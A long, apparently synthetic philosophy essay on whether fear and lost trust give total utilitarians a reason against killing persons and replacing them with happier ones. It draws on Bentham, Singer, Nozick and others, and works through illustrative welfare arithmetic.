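# Fear and lost trust as utilitarian reasons against treating persons as replaceable

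## What does it mean to treat persons as replaceable?

To treat persons as replaceable is to hold that killing one of them need not make the world worse, so long as someone at least as well off comes into existence instead. Few people believe this, but it follows from some forms of utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that does the most good for everyone it affects. Utilitarians who want to resist the conclusion have answers that go back to Jeremy Bentham's writings on crime in the late eighteenth century. Many of these answers concern the people left alive. People who knew that others might kill and replace them would live in fear and find it hard to trust or work with one another.

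### Welfare and its sum

The good that utilitarians count is welfare, or well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as how well a person's life is going for that person. The serenity of a Vermeer may be a good thing, but it is not welfare, because it is not good for the painting. Philosophers disagree over what welfare consists in. Hedonists think it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Others list things, such as friendship or knowledge, that they think are good for people whether or not people want them.

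Hedonistic utilitarianism, also called classical utilitarianism, counts only felt happiness and suffering. As Peter Singer (2011) states the view in *Practical Ethics*, an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness, minus suffering, for everyone affected as any alternative would.

This leaves open whose happiness to count, including whether to count people who will exist only if we create them. Total utilitarianism counts them, because it holds that we should maximise the sum of welfare, whoever has it and whether or not they exist yet. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calculates the sum by multiplying the number of people by their average welfare. A world of 100 people at level 10 is therefore as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since each totals 1,000 units. A total utilitarian can improve the world either by making existing people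 happier or by adding happy people, and has no reason to prefer one to the other when both add the same amount of welfare.

An example in *Practical Ethics* shows how odd this can seem. A couple are deciding whether to have children. Children would bring them joy but would also damage both their careers and keep them from backcountry hiking for several years. These advantages and drawbacks cancel out, as do those for everyone else affected except the children, who would probably enjoy their lives. On the total view, that likely enjoyment is a significant reason to have them, but Singer doubts that many couples would treat it as one.

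Singer calls the main alternative the prior existence view. It counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, and it fits the ordinary judgement about the couple. It has trouble with a different couple, who know that any child they conceive now will live in misery and die before its second birthday. Nearly everyone thinks they should not conceive it. But if the pleasure a possible child would feel is no reason to create it, it is hard to see why the pain it would feel should be a reason not to. Singer admits that his best explanation is not very good.

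### From the sum to replacement

A hedonistic utilitarian would naturally say that a painless killing is bad because it takes away the happiness the victim would have gone on to have. But as Singer points out, if ending a pleasant life is bad because it leaves less pleasure in the world, starting one would seem to be good because it adds pleasure. When the two effects are added together, the gain can offset the loss. Replaceability is the claim that creating one being can make up for the loss from killing another, provided the new one is at least as well off.

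The argument that one being can replace another began as a defence of eating bacon. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, his chapter on killing animals, called this "the replaceability argument" and conceded that utilitarians who accept the total view must agree with Stephen in principle. On that view, he wrote, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles for something valuable, and a broken receptacle does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He added that this is only a metaphor, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a being that feels it.

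Now apply the argument to people. Take a community of 1,000, each with 40 years left to live at 10 units of welfare a year. Each member has 400 units ahead, and the community as a whole has 400,000. Someone painlessly kills one member and creates in her place a person who will live for the same 40 years at 12 units a year. The killing loses 400 units and the new life supplies 480:

(12 × 40) − (10 × 40) = 80

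The exchange raises total welfare by 80 units, so on the total view it makes the world better. The units are only illustrative. Nobody knows how to measure a person's welfare to the nearest unit, and Singer declines to assign numbers at all when he compares the lives of different kinds of being. The figures can still show whether a consideration counts for or against the exchange, and how large it would have to be to change the result.

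The argument assumes that the new person can be added only if the first woman is killed. If the community had room for both, the same arithmetic would favour sparing the first woman and adding the second, since together they would have 880 units ahead of them. The example also makes the strong assumptions that the death causes no pain and that the other 999 members carry on exactly as before. Given all these assumptions, however, any gain would be enough to favour the killing, however small. A replacement at 10.1 units a year would suffice, since she would have 404 units ahead of her, compared with the victim's 400.

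Richard Yetter Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, observes that few of us would think it good for someone to die in the prime of life and be replaced by a "marginally happier substitute". Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, makes a similar point with a case that involves no killing. Compare saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either choice yields 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the existing one. A total utilitarian must say the two reasons are equally strong if the years are equally good and nobody else is affected.

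### Persons, and the reasons for not killing them

Singer uses "person" to mean a rational and self-aware being, one that knows it has a past and a future. He takes the idea from John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. By this definition, a newborn infant is human but not yet a person, and some animals may be persons. Singer discusses Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learnt sign language and who signed "Me, Washoe" when shown her reflection and asked who it was. The definition has no biological requirement, so a digital mind could in principle meet it.

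A reason against killing a person is direct if it rests on what the victim loses, and indirect if it rests on the effects on other people or on the results of having a general rule against killing. The loss of the victim's future happiness is a direct reason, but it applies to a contented mouse as well as a contented person, and a replacement can supply that happiness instead. For a hedonistic utilitarian, the fact that the victim was a person adds no further direct reason, because only what is felt counts, and someone who dies instantly does not feel the frustration of her plans. Any special protection for persons therefore has to be indirect, and Singer finds it in the anxiety of people who know that they too could be killed this way.

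In the book's editions from 1979 to 2011, he thought he also had a more direct reason against treating persons as replaceable. He was then a preference utilitarian, who counts the satisfaction of preferences as well as felt happiness, and he held that beings without self-consciousness are replaceable while persons are not. An animal with no conception of its own future cannot want to go on living, so killing it in its sleep and creating another like it thwarts no desire. A person does want to go on living, and the birth of somebody else does not satisfy that want.

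The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition, asked why new preferences could not outweigh old ones, since preference utilitarians are maximisers too. Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it only cancels a debt, just as nobody makes himself thirsty in order to drink water. McMahan objects that if satisfying new preferences is never a positive good, creating anyone looks like a mistake, because every life contains some unsatisfied desires. Singer avoided that result by allowing that happiness in new lives has value independent of preferences. But if that value is great enough to justify creating people despite their unsatisfied desires, enough of it must also be able to outweigh one existing person's desire to live.

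Singer once considered a mixed theory that applied the total view to beings that are not self-conscious and the prior existence view to those that are. Ingmar Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, notes that Singer dropped the suggestion in his second edition. Singer has now given up preference utilitarianism as well. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) describes himself as a hedonistic utilitarian and says that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties" of the position he held in 2011, which he does not try to repair.

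Other ways to keep persons from being replaceable each give up part of the theory that produced the problem. McMahan thinks that utilitarians can avoid the conclusion entirely only by adopting the prior existence view, on which the new person's 480 units are no reason to create her and the killing is simply a loss of 400. He rejects that view because of the miserable child, and relies on moral constraints against killing that no utilitarian accepts as basic. Chappell stays closer to utilitarianism. He proposes that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, and that a utilitarian can count this as a separate loss. If the loss came to 100 units, the exchange in the example would leave the world 20 units worse off. But a hedonist cannot count this loss, because the victim never feels it. Even if it is counted, a happier replacement could outweigh it. A new person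 at 15 units a year would have 600 units ahead, which is 100 more than the total loss of 500.

A total utilitarian who counts only felt happiness must therefore rely on the indirect reasons. In the example, the killing was wrong on this view if frightening the other 999 members, or making them stop relying on one another, reduced happiness by more than 80 units. Bentham, Singer and R. M. Hare all give reasons to expect such losses, either from the fear itself or from the weakening of a rule that serves people well.

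Their appeal to fear and lost trust suits a society that continues after the killing, whose members hear of it and conclude that they could be killed too. But the replacement calculation also applies to whole populations. Singer pointed out that if the aim is to have as many happy beings as possible, Stephen's argument implies that we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for many more small, happy animals. He meant this to embarrass meat eaters. The philosopher Derek Shiller has since argued in earnest that humanity might give way to artificial successors with better lives. In the community of 1,000, replacing every member with someone who has 12 units a year loses 400,000 units and creates 480,000, a gain of 80,000. By the end, everyone who might have been afraid is dead. How do fear and distrust change this calculation, and do they still change it when everyone is replaced?

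## How did Bentham count the fear that a crime spreads?

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) was trying to design a code of criminal law, not thinking about replacing people with happier ones. He wanted to work out which acts the code should forbid and how severely it should punish them. As a utilitarian, he had to add up all the harm a crime does, including the harm to people the criminal never meets.

In *Theory of Legislation*, Bentham sorted this harm into three "orders" of evil. The wording is only partly his. Étienne Dumont, his Swiss editor, compiled the book in French from Bentham's manuscripts, and Richard Hildreth later translated it into English. Dumont admitted in his preface that he had translated the ideas rather than the words, had written some entire chapters from notes, and had added "some ornaments". The philosopher Steven Sverdlik, in the second part of *Bentham's Project of Applied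 Ethics, c. 1780* (2025), describes a similar history for *The Rationale of Punishment*, which Dumont also compiled. Bentham declined to review the translation, and it remains unclear how many of the words are his. But he set out the main distinctions in his own English in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), so readers can check Dumont's version against it.

### Three orders of evil

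Bentham's main example is a robbery in which a man attacks a traveller on the road, beats him and takes his money. Bentham calls the harm to the traveller and to particular people connected with him evil of the first order. The traveller suffers injuries, fear during the attack and the loss of his money. His wife and children share his distress, and his creditors wait longer for payment. In *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*, the matching chapter of the *Introduction*, Bentham adds a son who was expecting some of the money and a father to whom the traveller turns for help.

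Evil of the second order spreads through the community to people nobody could name in advance. After a robbery on a road, news spreads through the neighbourhood and the papers, and others who use the road begin to worry. Bentham calls this worry "alarm", the pain of fearing that one will suffer the same evil as someone else. It counts in the utilitarian sum like any other pain. How much alarm a person feels depends on how near she lives to the place, how often she travels, how much money she carries, how brave she is and how badly the robber treated his victim.

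The other part of the second order is danger, the probability that one harmful act will lead to more of the same kind. Bentham argued that one robbery can lead to another by setting an example, even though its proceeds are no use to the second robber. The first robbery may give someone the idea and make the crime look easier than it is. It also weakens the motives that hold him back. Each unpunished robbery makes punishment seem less certain and shows that at least one more person does not share the public's indignation, so the next robber has less shame to fear.

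Evil of the third order is the collapse of effort that comes when alarm is strong and lasting. A labourer who expects to lose whatever he produces works only enough to avoid starving, and brambles take over good fields. In Bentham's account, the first act of violence discourages only the timid. After the second, prudent people start to cut back their businesses. If the attacks become habitual, some people leave and the rest lose the will to work. He argued that industry recovers from any single disaster, even a devastating war, and that only a lasting cause, such as a tyrannical government, can destroy it.

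The third order comes from Dumont's version. The chapter in the *Introduction* divides the harm of an act into only two parts, which correspond to the first and second orders. The evidence for the third order is also thin. Bentham compared lands that had prospered under the Roman Empire and declined under Turkish rule with the farms and ports of colonial North America, and credited the whole difference to security, though many other things could explain it. As Sverdlik points out, Bentham had almost no data on the effects of crimes or punishments and often had to rely on what he already believed about human psychology. His analysis is therefore more useful for identifying where a crime will cause losses than for estimating their size.

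### When alarm and danger come apart

Alarm depends on what people believe, while danger depends on what is likely to happen. The two usually go together, but people can be terrified of a conspiracy that does not exist, or feel safe when a real one is about to break out. A false report of robbers can likewise frighten a whole district.

In some of Bentham's cases, an act creates danger but little alarm. When a corrupt judge or a lying witness lets a guilty man go free, the man may commit more crimes and others may follow his example, but the public hardly notices because nobody in particular expects to suffer. Bentham had also heard that in some Italian states people who testified against brigands had to flee from the brigands' friends. Their fate caused little alarm, since anyone could avoid it by keeping quiet. But as more people kept quiet, it became safer to be a brigand, so the danger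 grew even though alarm fell.

Sverdlik (2024), in the first part of *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, also reads the distinction as one between a real probability and people's response to an apparent one. He points out that Bentham does not explain how danger should enter a utilitarian calculation. One natural answer is to multiply the harm of each further crime by the increase in its probability.

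That answer has an awkward result when applied to replacement, which Bentham had no occasion to notice. In the community of 1,000, a replacement that affected nobody else was a gain of 80 units. If other replacements would have the same result, then on the total view, making them more likely is an expected gain, before counting the effects on the survivors. Danger still counts against the killing if its example might encourage people to kill without creating anyone, or to create someone who turns out to be miserable. But where replacements go as planned, the case against the killing has to rest mostly on alarm. Alarm still counts because fear is painful whether or not the feared event would be bad overall.

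### How much the fear weighs

Bentham proposed deciding whether an act should be a crime by opening two accounts, one for all the pleasures it produces and one for all the pains. He thought the first order alone was enough to make an assault committed out of hatred a crime, because the victim's pain is greater and lasts longer than the attacker's satisfaction. But theft can produce more pleasure than pain in the first order. A starving beggar who steals a loaf from a rich man's house may save his own life, while the rich man loses almost nothing. Someone who robs the public treasury likewise enriches himself while taking from each taxpayer an amount too small to notice. Bentham conceded that severe laws against such acts would be hard to justify by the first order alone, and he thought only the evil of the second order made them crimes.

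Stealing the loaf is like replacing a person in that the direct effects are good on balance, so any objection has to come from the effects on everyone else. To cancel the gain of 80 units, the other 999 members of the community would each have to lose a little over 0.08 units through fear. That is about three days of happiness at the ordinary rate of 10 units a year. If fear made each of them 1 per cent less happy for the remaining 40 years, they would lose 3,996 units in total, about 50 times the gain.

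These figures help to explain why Bentham expected fear to outweigh the direct benefits of a crime. But fear does not rule out replacement in principle, because a large enough improvement could outweigh any given amount of fear. If the new person had enjoyed 30 units a year instead of 12, the exchange would have gained 800 units, and fear would have had to take about a month's happiness from each of the others to cancel that gain.

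In one passage Bentham rated alarm far higher. He wrote that if a fanatic murders someone for heresy, the alarm may exceed the evil of the first order "many million times". This is hard to believe if the victim's lost future counts as part of the first order. Suppose the victim had 400 units ahead of him, like the woman in the example. If the alarm were a million times as great and spread across a country of ten million people, each person would lose 40 units, or four years of happiness. The phrase may be one of Dumont's embellishments. The argument needs only Bentham's more careful claim in the *Introduction*, that alarm is smaller than the direct harm for each person but affects so many more people that it is much greater in total.

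How far alarm spreads depends on who has reason to feel threatened, as several examples in the criminal law section of *Theory of Legislation* show. A man who murders a relative for an inheritance may have a worse character than a highway robber who kills, but the robber causes more alarm. Most people trust their heirs, but anyone might meet a robber. A killing for revenge frightens mainly people with enemies. A guardian who steals from the child in his care causes hardly any general alarm, because few people are in that child's position. Intention also matters, because someone who harms others deliberately may do it again, while someone who does so by accident will probably regret it. An offence that requires the victim's consent cannot cause much alarm, because people can refuse.

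By these standards, killing people in order to replace them would be very alarming. A killer who wanted only to raise total welfare would have a reason to kill anyone whose replacement would be happier. Few people could be sure that no happier person was possible, and having no enemies would not protect them. Bentham would expect even more alarm if officials did the killing. He thought that people in special positions usually cause less alarm than ordinary criminals, but he made an exception for those with power over many others. Even an honest judge who mistakenly condemns an innocent man to death can frighten everyone, though Bentham thought that removing an incompetent judge would end the fear at once. The alarm at an ordinary crime lasts until someone punishes the culprit. If the law permitted replacement, there would be nobody to remove or punish, so the fear would have no obvious end.

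### Security and expectation

Bentham gave fear this much weight because of how people depend on the future. In his discussion of civil law, he called security the law's principal object. He thought that animals live only in the present, while human beings also feel pleasure and pain in advance. Expectation connects the present moments of a person's life to the later ones and lets her follow a general plan. It even reaches past her death to the next generation. He therefore argued that the law must protect people from losses now and also assure them, as far as possible, about the whole future they can imagine.

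Bentham analyzed the fear that a crime spreads mainly in the case of property. An attack on property deprives the owner of its use and causes him the pain of losing something he had built his plans around. Those harms fall only on the victim, but the attack also makes other owners afraid of losing what they have, and in time it discourages them from working. Bentham observed that this fear spoils even the goods people keep, because they hide their valuables, take tiresome precautions and enjoy their wealth in secret. A similar argument applies with more force to life, because nearly all of a person's other expectations depend on her being alive. People who feared being replaced could lose some of the value of the years they lived, and might also become less willing to rely on one another.

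Bentham's treatment of equality shows how seriously he took this fear. He held that total happiness rises as wealth becomes more equal, since a prince as rich as a thousand farmers is unlikely to be a thousand times as happy as one of them. This favors taking from the prince, but Bentham said that equality must give way when it conflicts with security. If the state could seize property whenever someone else would get more happiness from it, nobody's property would be safe. The state would also have to keep seizing it, because new inequalities would appear the next day. He thought people would then stop working and society would collapse. A utilitarian can say much the same about replacing people. Moving welfare from one person to another may lower total welfare once everyone knows that such transfers are allowed, even if the transfer would otherwise raise it.

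Bentham allowed some transfers, choosing ones that would cause little or no fear. When an owner died without a will or close relatives, he thought the law could spread the estate more equally, because the new owners had not yet formed any expectations about it. He also distinguished taxes from seizures, which come without warning and seem to put everything else at risk. A tax also takes people's money, but it is regular and expected, so it causes only evil of the first order, with no alarm and no discouragement to industry.

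Even if regular taxes cause no alarm, regular, well-publicised killings still might. Bentham defended taxes as the price of protecting what people had left, since a state without money could not defend anyone's property. A person who is going to be killed has nothing left to protect. Giving her notice removes the surprise but also gives her longer to be afraid.

### Infants and animals

Bentham thought an act could cause no alarm if it endangered only beings incapable of fear. His example was the killing of a newborn baby with its parents' consent, which he said could not give "the slightest inquietude to the most timid imagination". *Discussing infanticide* (2013), a short article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, explains that this is because everyone who hears about such a killing is already too old to be a victim of one. Without the parents' consent, Bentham said, the alarm would be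 almost as great as at the killing of an adult, because parents would fear for their own children.

Bentham was arguing against the death penalty for mothers who killed their newborns out of shame. He still wanted the law to mark the act with public disgrace, because it might lead to other cruelties and reflected badly on the character of the person who did it. Yet he said that it caused no evil of either the first or the second order. Dumont's editing alone cannot explain this, since First Things' *Throwing out the Baby with Bentham* finds an argument in favour of infanticide in another of Bentham's works, the third volume of *Not Paul, but Jesus*.

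He said something similar about animals in a footnote to *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, the last chapter of the *Introduction*. The note is famous for defending animals against cruelty on the ground that what matters is whether they can suffer, but in it Bentham also saw nothing wrong with killing them for food. He wrote that they have no "long-protracted anticipations of future misery" and are never the worse for being dead. He added that a quick death at human hands may spare them a slower one in nature.

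In a manuscript that Sverdlik quotes, Bentham wrote that killing a man is the worst crime against man because of the terror it strikes into other men. He added that other animals do not know they are going to die, so killing them "is nothing" and only tormenting them does harm.

Sverdlik, in *Bentham and Criminal Law* (2023), thinks Bentham misapplied his own theory. If pleasure is good, a cow that dies today may lose years of pleasant life, even if it never thought about them. The same is true of a person, and Sverdlik takes this lost pleasure to be the main reason death is usually bad. A passage on property in *Theory of Legislation* supports him, because Bentham says there that losing a good is a loss even if one knew nothing about it. If that is true of an inheritance one never heard of, it is hard to see why it should not be true of the life a baby would have had.

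Sverdlik's correction makes killing babies and animals much harder to justify when nothing takes their place. It is a weaker objection to replacing them, because a new being can make up for the lost pleasure. Bentham was probably wrong to treat terror as the main harm of murder in general, but his account fits replacement rather well.

### What alarm requires

Bentham's definition and examples of alarm imply three conditions for it, though he never listed them. Someone must be alive after the killing to feel alarm, must have heard of the killing, and must believe that she or someone she cares about could be next.

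Alarm is a pain that one person feels because of what happened to another, so it requires survivors. Bentham counted the victim's own fear separately. He included the traveller's fear of a beating in the harm of the robbery itself, and he would presumably treat the terror of someone who knows she is about to be killed in the same way. A sudden death would spare her that terror but could still alarm the people who hear about it later.

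A killing that nobody finds out about causes no alarm, however many people it puts in danger. If people believe that the victim died naturally, for example, they have no reason to fear a killer. But Bentham thought that a known crime by an unknown criminal was especially frightening, because the culprit might strike again and other would-be criminals might expect to escape as easily. A rumour of killings can also cause alarm, even if no one has died.

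The belief that one could be next explains the difference between the robber and the murderous heir, and the lack of alarm at infanticide. The belief can be mistaken, and it can concern someone else, as when parents fear for a child too young to be afraid. But someone has to be able to foresee a threat to a life she expects to continue, and that ability is part of what makes a being a person in Singer's sense.

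## Why does Singer think fear gives persons special protection?

Singer, like Bentham, starts from the fact that people can look ahead, but he uses it to answer a different question. In *Practical Ethics* he asks what could justify the belief that human life is sacred. He finds two claims in this belief, that it is especially serious to kill a member of the species *Homo sapiens* and that it is especially serious to kill a person. He rejects the first because he thinks species matters no more than race. He thinks the second is more defensible, and he argues that even a hedonistic utilitarian can accept it, because persons worry about being killed.

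### The argument from anxiety

Singer gives the argument in one paragraph. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A person knows that she has a future.
2. She also knows that something could cut it short.
3. If she thinks this is likely to happen at any moment, she will be anxious now and will probably enjoy her life less.
4. If she knows that people like her very rarely die at the hands of others, she will worry less.
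5. A prohibition on killing persons makes such killings rare.
6. The prohibition therefore makes people happier than they would be without it, which gives a hedonistic utilitarian a reason to support it.

Singer does not state the fifth step, but he needs it. The argument depends on how people respond to laws and moral rules as well as to danger. He does not estimate how much happiness is at stake.

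The argument does not apply to beings with no conception of their own future, though they may still feel fear. A fish struggles when it is caught on a hook, but Singer thinks this shows only that it wants the pain or fear to stop, not that it would prefer to be alive in the future. If someone killed a fish instantly, the other fish in the pond would not worry afterwards about being killed too.

Singer presents this as a hedonistic utilitarian's reasoning. As a preference utilitarian at the time, he could also object that killing a person thwarts her desires and may make pointless everything she had been trying to do for months or years. He lists four possible reasons for thinking it especially serious to kill a person: the effects on others, the victim's thwarted desires, a right to life, and respect for autonomy. He thinks that when utilitarians reason about what matters fundamentally, hedonists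 can accept only the effects on others, while preference utilitarians can also accept the thwarted desires. Both might still encourage people to believe in a right to life and to respect autonomy in everyday life, because such beliefs usually lead to good results.

Since becoming a hedonist, Singer has had to rely on the effects of killing on others. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes a passage from *The Point of View of the Universe*, which Singer wrote with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in 2014. They ask whether killing self-aware beings might be worse because they are capable of greater pleasure, and answer that they are presumably capable of greater misery too. They then appeal to indirect reasons, arguing that killing a human being is likely to cause more unhappiness to those close to the victim, and more anxiety to others who fear the same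 fate, than killing an animal would. Zuolo comments that this hedonistic account endorses replaceability even more clearly than Singer's earlier one. The book also discusses replaceability directly, but McMahan finds that discussion brief and inconclusive.

### One killing, known and unknown

In the community of 1,000, killing one woman and creating a happier person gained 80 units when nobody else was affected. Suppose instead that the other 999 members hear about it. Each of them loses 0.1 units over the following year, which is 1 per cent of a year's happiness, and then the worry fades. The fear costs 99.9 units in all, and the exchange now makes the world worse:

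80 − 99.9 = −19.9

The figure of 0.1 is a guess, but not an excessive one. If people expected one such killing a year, each would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being next. That is a much lower risk than the person in Singer's argument fears, who thinks death is likely at any moment. But a one in 1,000 chance of losing roughly 400 units is an expected loss of 0.4 units, four times what the example assumes people lose by worrying about it.

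The result also depends on how many people find out. If only 700 did, they would lose 70 units in total, and the exchange would produce a net gain of 10 units. If nobody did, the net gain would be the full 80.

Singer accepts that secrecy has this effect. He says the indirect reason applies only if other persons may learn of the killing and become afraid of murder, or gloomy about their chances of reaching old age. He adds, following Hare, that people may do better to keep to a firm principle against killing than to judge each case by its results. This separate reason does not depend on the secret killing frightening anyone.

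But even if secrecy led the woman's friends to believe that she had died naturally, they would still miss her, and a loss of 8 units for each of ten friends would cancel the gain. The full 80 units would remain only if nobody mourned her or the newcomer also made up for the grief.

### Is fear the wrong reason?

Singer admits there is something odd about objecting to murder because of its effect on other people, and says that only a "tough-minded hedonistic utilitarian" would be untroubled by this. Ewin (1972), in *What Is Wrong with Killing People?*, thought that explanations of this kind missed the point entirely. He observed that it is just as wrong to kill someone who has no friends, relatives or dependants, so the reason must have "something to do with him, not with his mother or maiden aunt".

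One of Ewin's targets was the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who had argued that if murder became common, the general feeling of insecurity would take up time that people could spend better. Ewin replied that tiddlywinks would also take up such time if it became common. This is a little unfair to the argument from fear, since insecurity is also unpleasant, and a hedonist can count the unpleasantness as well as the wasted time. But explaining the wrongness of murder by the fear it causes other people still leaves out the victim.

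Ewin also imagined a man in unbearable pain who has arranged for his doctor to kill him, in a society where this is legal. Before the appointment, an intruder who knows nothing about the arrangement shoots him for the joy of killing. Ewin thought the consequences were the same as if the doctor had killed him, but that the intruder had committed murder and the doctor would not have. A utilitarian could deny that the consequences are the same, because people have reason to fear a man who shoots strangers for pleasure, but not a doctor who acts only on request. This gives the right verdict on the intruder, though perhaps not for the right reason. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, rejects classical utilitarianism partly because he thinks it explains even its correct conclusions about killing in the wrong way.

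Ewin conceded that our attitudes to death are connected to our idea of murder. He wrote that if everyone believed death led to a pleasant heaven, we probably would not have the concept of murder. But this is a claim about why people have the concept, and it does not imply that a particular murder is wrong only because it frightens or upsets somebody.

Maclean (1993), in *The Elimination of Morality*, made a related complaint about how some bioethicists treat infants. Her main example was John Harris, who held that killing an infant cannot wrong the infant, because it cannot yet value its own life, though it may still wrong the people who love the infant or want to bring it up. Maclean compared the infant, on this view, to a pet or a piece of furniture, since its protection depends entirely on other people's interest in it. She was not writing about the fear of murder, and Harris thought that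 killing an adult normally does wrong the adult. But if fear is the only special reason against killing persons, adults' special protection also depends on how other people feel. Maclean thought it a mistake even to look for a further reason not to kill babies, because their being babies was reason enough.

Singer responds to the criticism that his argument is odd by saying that he is explaining only why killing a person is *especially* wrong, compared with killing a being that is not a person. A hedonist can still object directly to the killing because the victim loses her future happiness, and this objection applies even if no one else finds out about the killing.

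This is a good reply in the case of an ordinary murder. If someone killed the woman in the example and created nobody, she would lose 400 units and the others would lose 99.9 through fear. Her own loss would make up about four fifths of the harm, and it would remain if she had no friends and the killer kept his secret. Replacement is different, as the changes in total welfare show:

| | All 999 others learn of it | Nobody learns of it |
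|---|---|---|
| Killing without replacement | −499.9 | −400 |
| Killing with replacement | −19.9 | +80 |

Killing the woman without replacing her is bad whether or not anyone hears about it. But if a new person replaces her, that person's 480 units more than make up for the 400 she loses, so the direct objection on which Singer's reply relies is no longer enough to make the killing wrong. In this example only fear can make it wrong, and that depends on what her neighbours hear. Ewin's complaint therefore applies to replacement even if Singer has answered it for ordinary murder.

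A hedonist may not need to appeal to effects on others even to explain why killing persons is worse than killing other beings. In a note to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson questions Singer's claim that classical utilitarians have to rely on such effects. One could support this doubt by pointing out, as McMahan does in another context, that persons' lives typically contain much more happiness than the lives of animals that are not self-conscious. Suppose a mouse has two years left at 2 units a year. Killing it loses 4 units, while killing the woman loses 400, without counting anyone else's feelings.

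Persson's point could explain why one mouse cannot replace a person, although a hundred such mice could. But it does not rule out replacing one person with another, whose life can contain at least as much happiness as the victim's. A hedonist who accepted the point would still need fear, or some other indirect reason, to object to the exchange.

### Fear when there is compensation

Fear can also be a reason to prohibit an act under non-utilitarian theories. The philosopher Robert Nozick believed that people have rights that limit what others may do to them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why a society should prohibit harmful acts at all. It could instead allow them as long as the culprit fully compensates the victim, leaving her no worse off in her own view than before.

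Part of his answer was that people would be afraid. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 might think that person was lucky. But if a stranger tells him that he may break the man's arm in the next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will probably spend the month jumping at noises behind him. He would not be afraid in this way if the stranger had said he might take the man's car and pay for it.

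An attacker could offer to pay his victim for the fear as well as for a broken arm. But if the law allowed such attacks, many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and no particular attacker would have caused their fear. Nozick asked who would compensate them. He concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated.

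He considered someone who announces that he will attack people at will and pay everyone whom the announcement frightens. Almost nobody could afford this, and people might still worry about announcements they had not heard. In the replacement example, the gain of 80 units would not cover the 99.9 lost through fear. The gain might cover the loss if the newcomer were happier, but a total utilitarian would not require anyone to pay the frightened people, only that the gain be larger than their loss.

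In the argument about meat, as Singer describes it, the benefit to the next animal compensates for the loss to the one killed. The man with the broken arm receives his $2,000 himself, but the woman in the example gets nothing from her successor's happiness. Nozick was puzzled that people should fear an injury when they think the injury and the payment together are good for them. He suggested that people fear part of what is going to happen, whether or not they welcome the whole. Fear of replacement is easier to understand, because the person who will die receives none of the benefit.

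Nozick wondered whether this argument was too utilitarian. He observed that it considers the effects of society permitting an act as well as the effects of someone performing it. People may be afraid because they know the law permits attacks, even if nobody has been attacked recently. He therefore doubted that attackers could remove the fear by paying their victims to keep quiet. Everyone would still know that attacks were legal, and nobody could estimate the risk if all reports were suppressed. Likewise, a government that concealed individual replacements would still frighten people if everyone knew the law allowed them, though a lone killer whom nobody suspected would not.

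A general practice can also have different effects from each act taken separately. Nozick pointed out that a single risky act may not worry anyone, because it is unlikely to hurt any given person, while a large number of such acts may worry everybody. One fewer act would probably leave people just as afraid. Suppose officials replace ten members of the community in a year, and the resulting fear takes 1 unit from everyone. The replacements add 800 units and the fear takes away about 1,000, so the practice loses about 200. But if nine replacements would have caused as much fear as ten, each one still adds 80 units when considered separately. A hedonist would then have good reason to want the practice prohibited, but the fear would give an official no reason to refrain from any one of the killings.

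Nozick had other objections to such acts besides fear. He held that society may prohibit an act only if it crosses the boundary of someone's rights, not merely because it makes other people worse off. He also objected that a system of harm followed by compensation uses people as means. He needed fear only to help explain why compensation does not make some rights violations acceptable. A hedonistic utilitarian cannot start from such rights, and once the replacement has made up for the victim's lost happiness, must rely much more on fear to object to the act.

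Nozick was also unsure how deep an explanation fear provides. He asked whether people who grew up among frequent and unpredictable attacks would be very afraid of them, or would learn to tolerate the risk as part of life. He noted that their fear might be hard to detect if it took the form of general tension. But if they became used to the attacks, he thought, fear would not be a very deep reason for prohibiting them. The same possibility weakens Singer's argument. If the other 999 members of the community became used to replacement and lost only 0.05 units each, their total loss from fear would be just under 50 units. The exchange would then produce a net gain of about 30 units, although the woman who was killed would have lost as much as before.

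## How would known replaceability weaken trust and cooperation?

People can get used to a risk and still take it into account. Suppose the other 999 members of the community have grown so used to replacement that the exchange still gains about 30 units. They still know that anyone they deal with may be gone next year. A woman who accepts this calmly may still refuse to lend a neighbour money for ten years, train an apprentice or start a business that depends on a partner. If each of the 999 lost a little over 0.03 units through such caution, about one day's happiness, the remaining gain would be wiped out.

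Bentham's evil of the third order is also a loss of effort, but lasting alarm causes it. The caution described here requires only beliefs about what other people will do and how long they will be around. Habit might end people's fear, but it would not end this caution as long as those beliefs were true.

People would also have a reason to keep secrets. Someone who kills to raise total welfare would look for victims who are likely to have less happy futures than their replacements. Anyone with depression or a painful chronic illness would then be wise to hide it, even from her doctor, and might go without help as a result. This follows from how victims would be chosen, but nobody has observed it, since no society has had such a practice.

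### What a known code leads people to expect

The economist John Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian mainly because he thought that moral codes do much of their good by shaping what people expect of one another. Harsanyi (1985), in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, explains that for an act utilitarian, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility in the situation. For a rule utilitarian, it is the act that follows the correct rule, which is the rule that would have the highest expected utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations.

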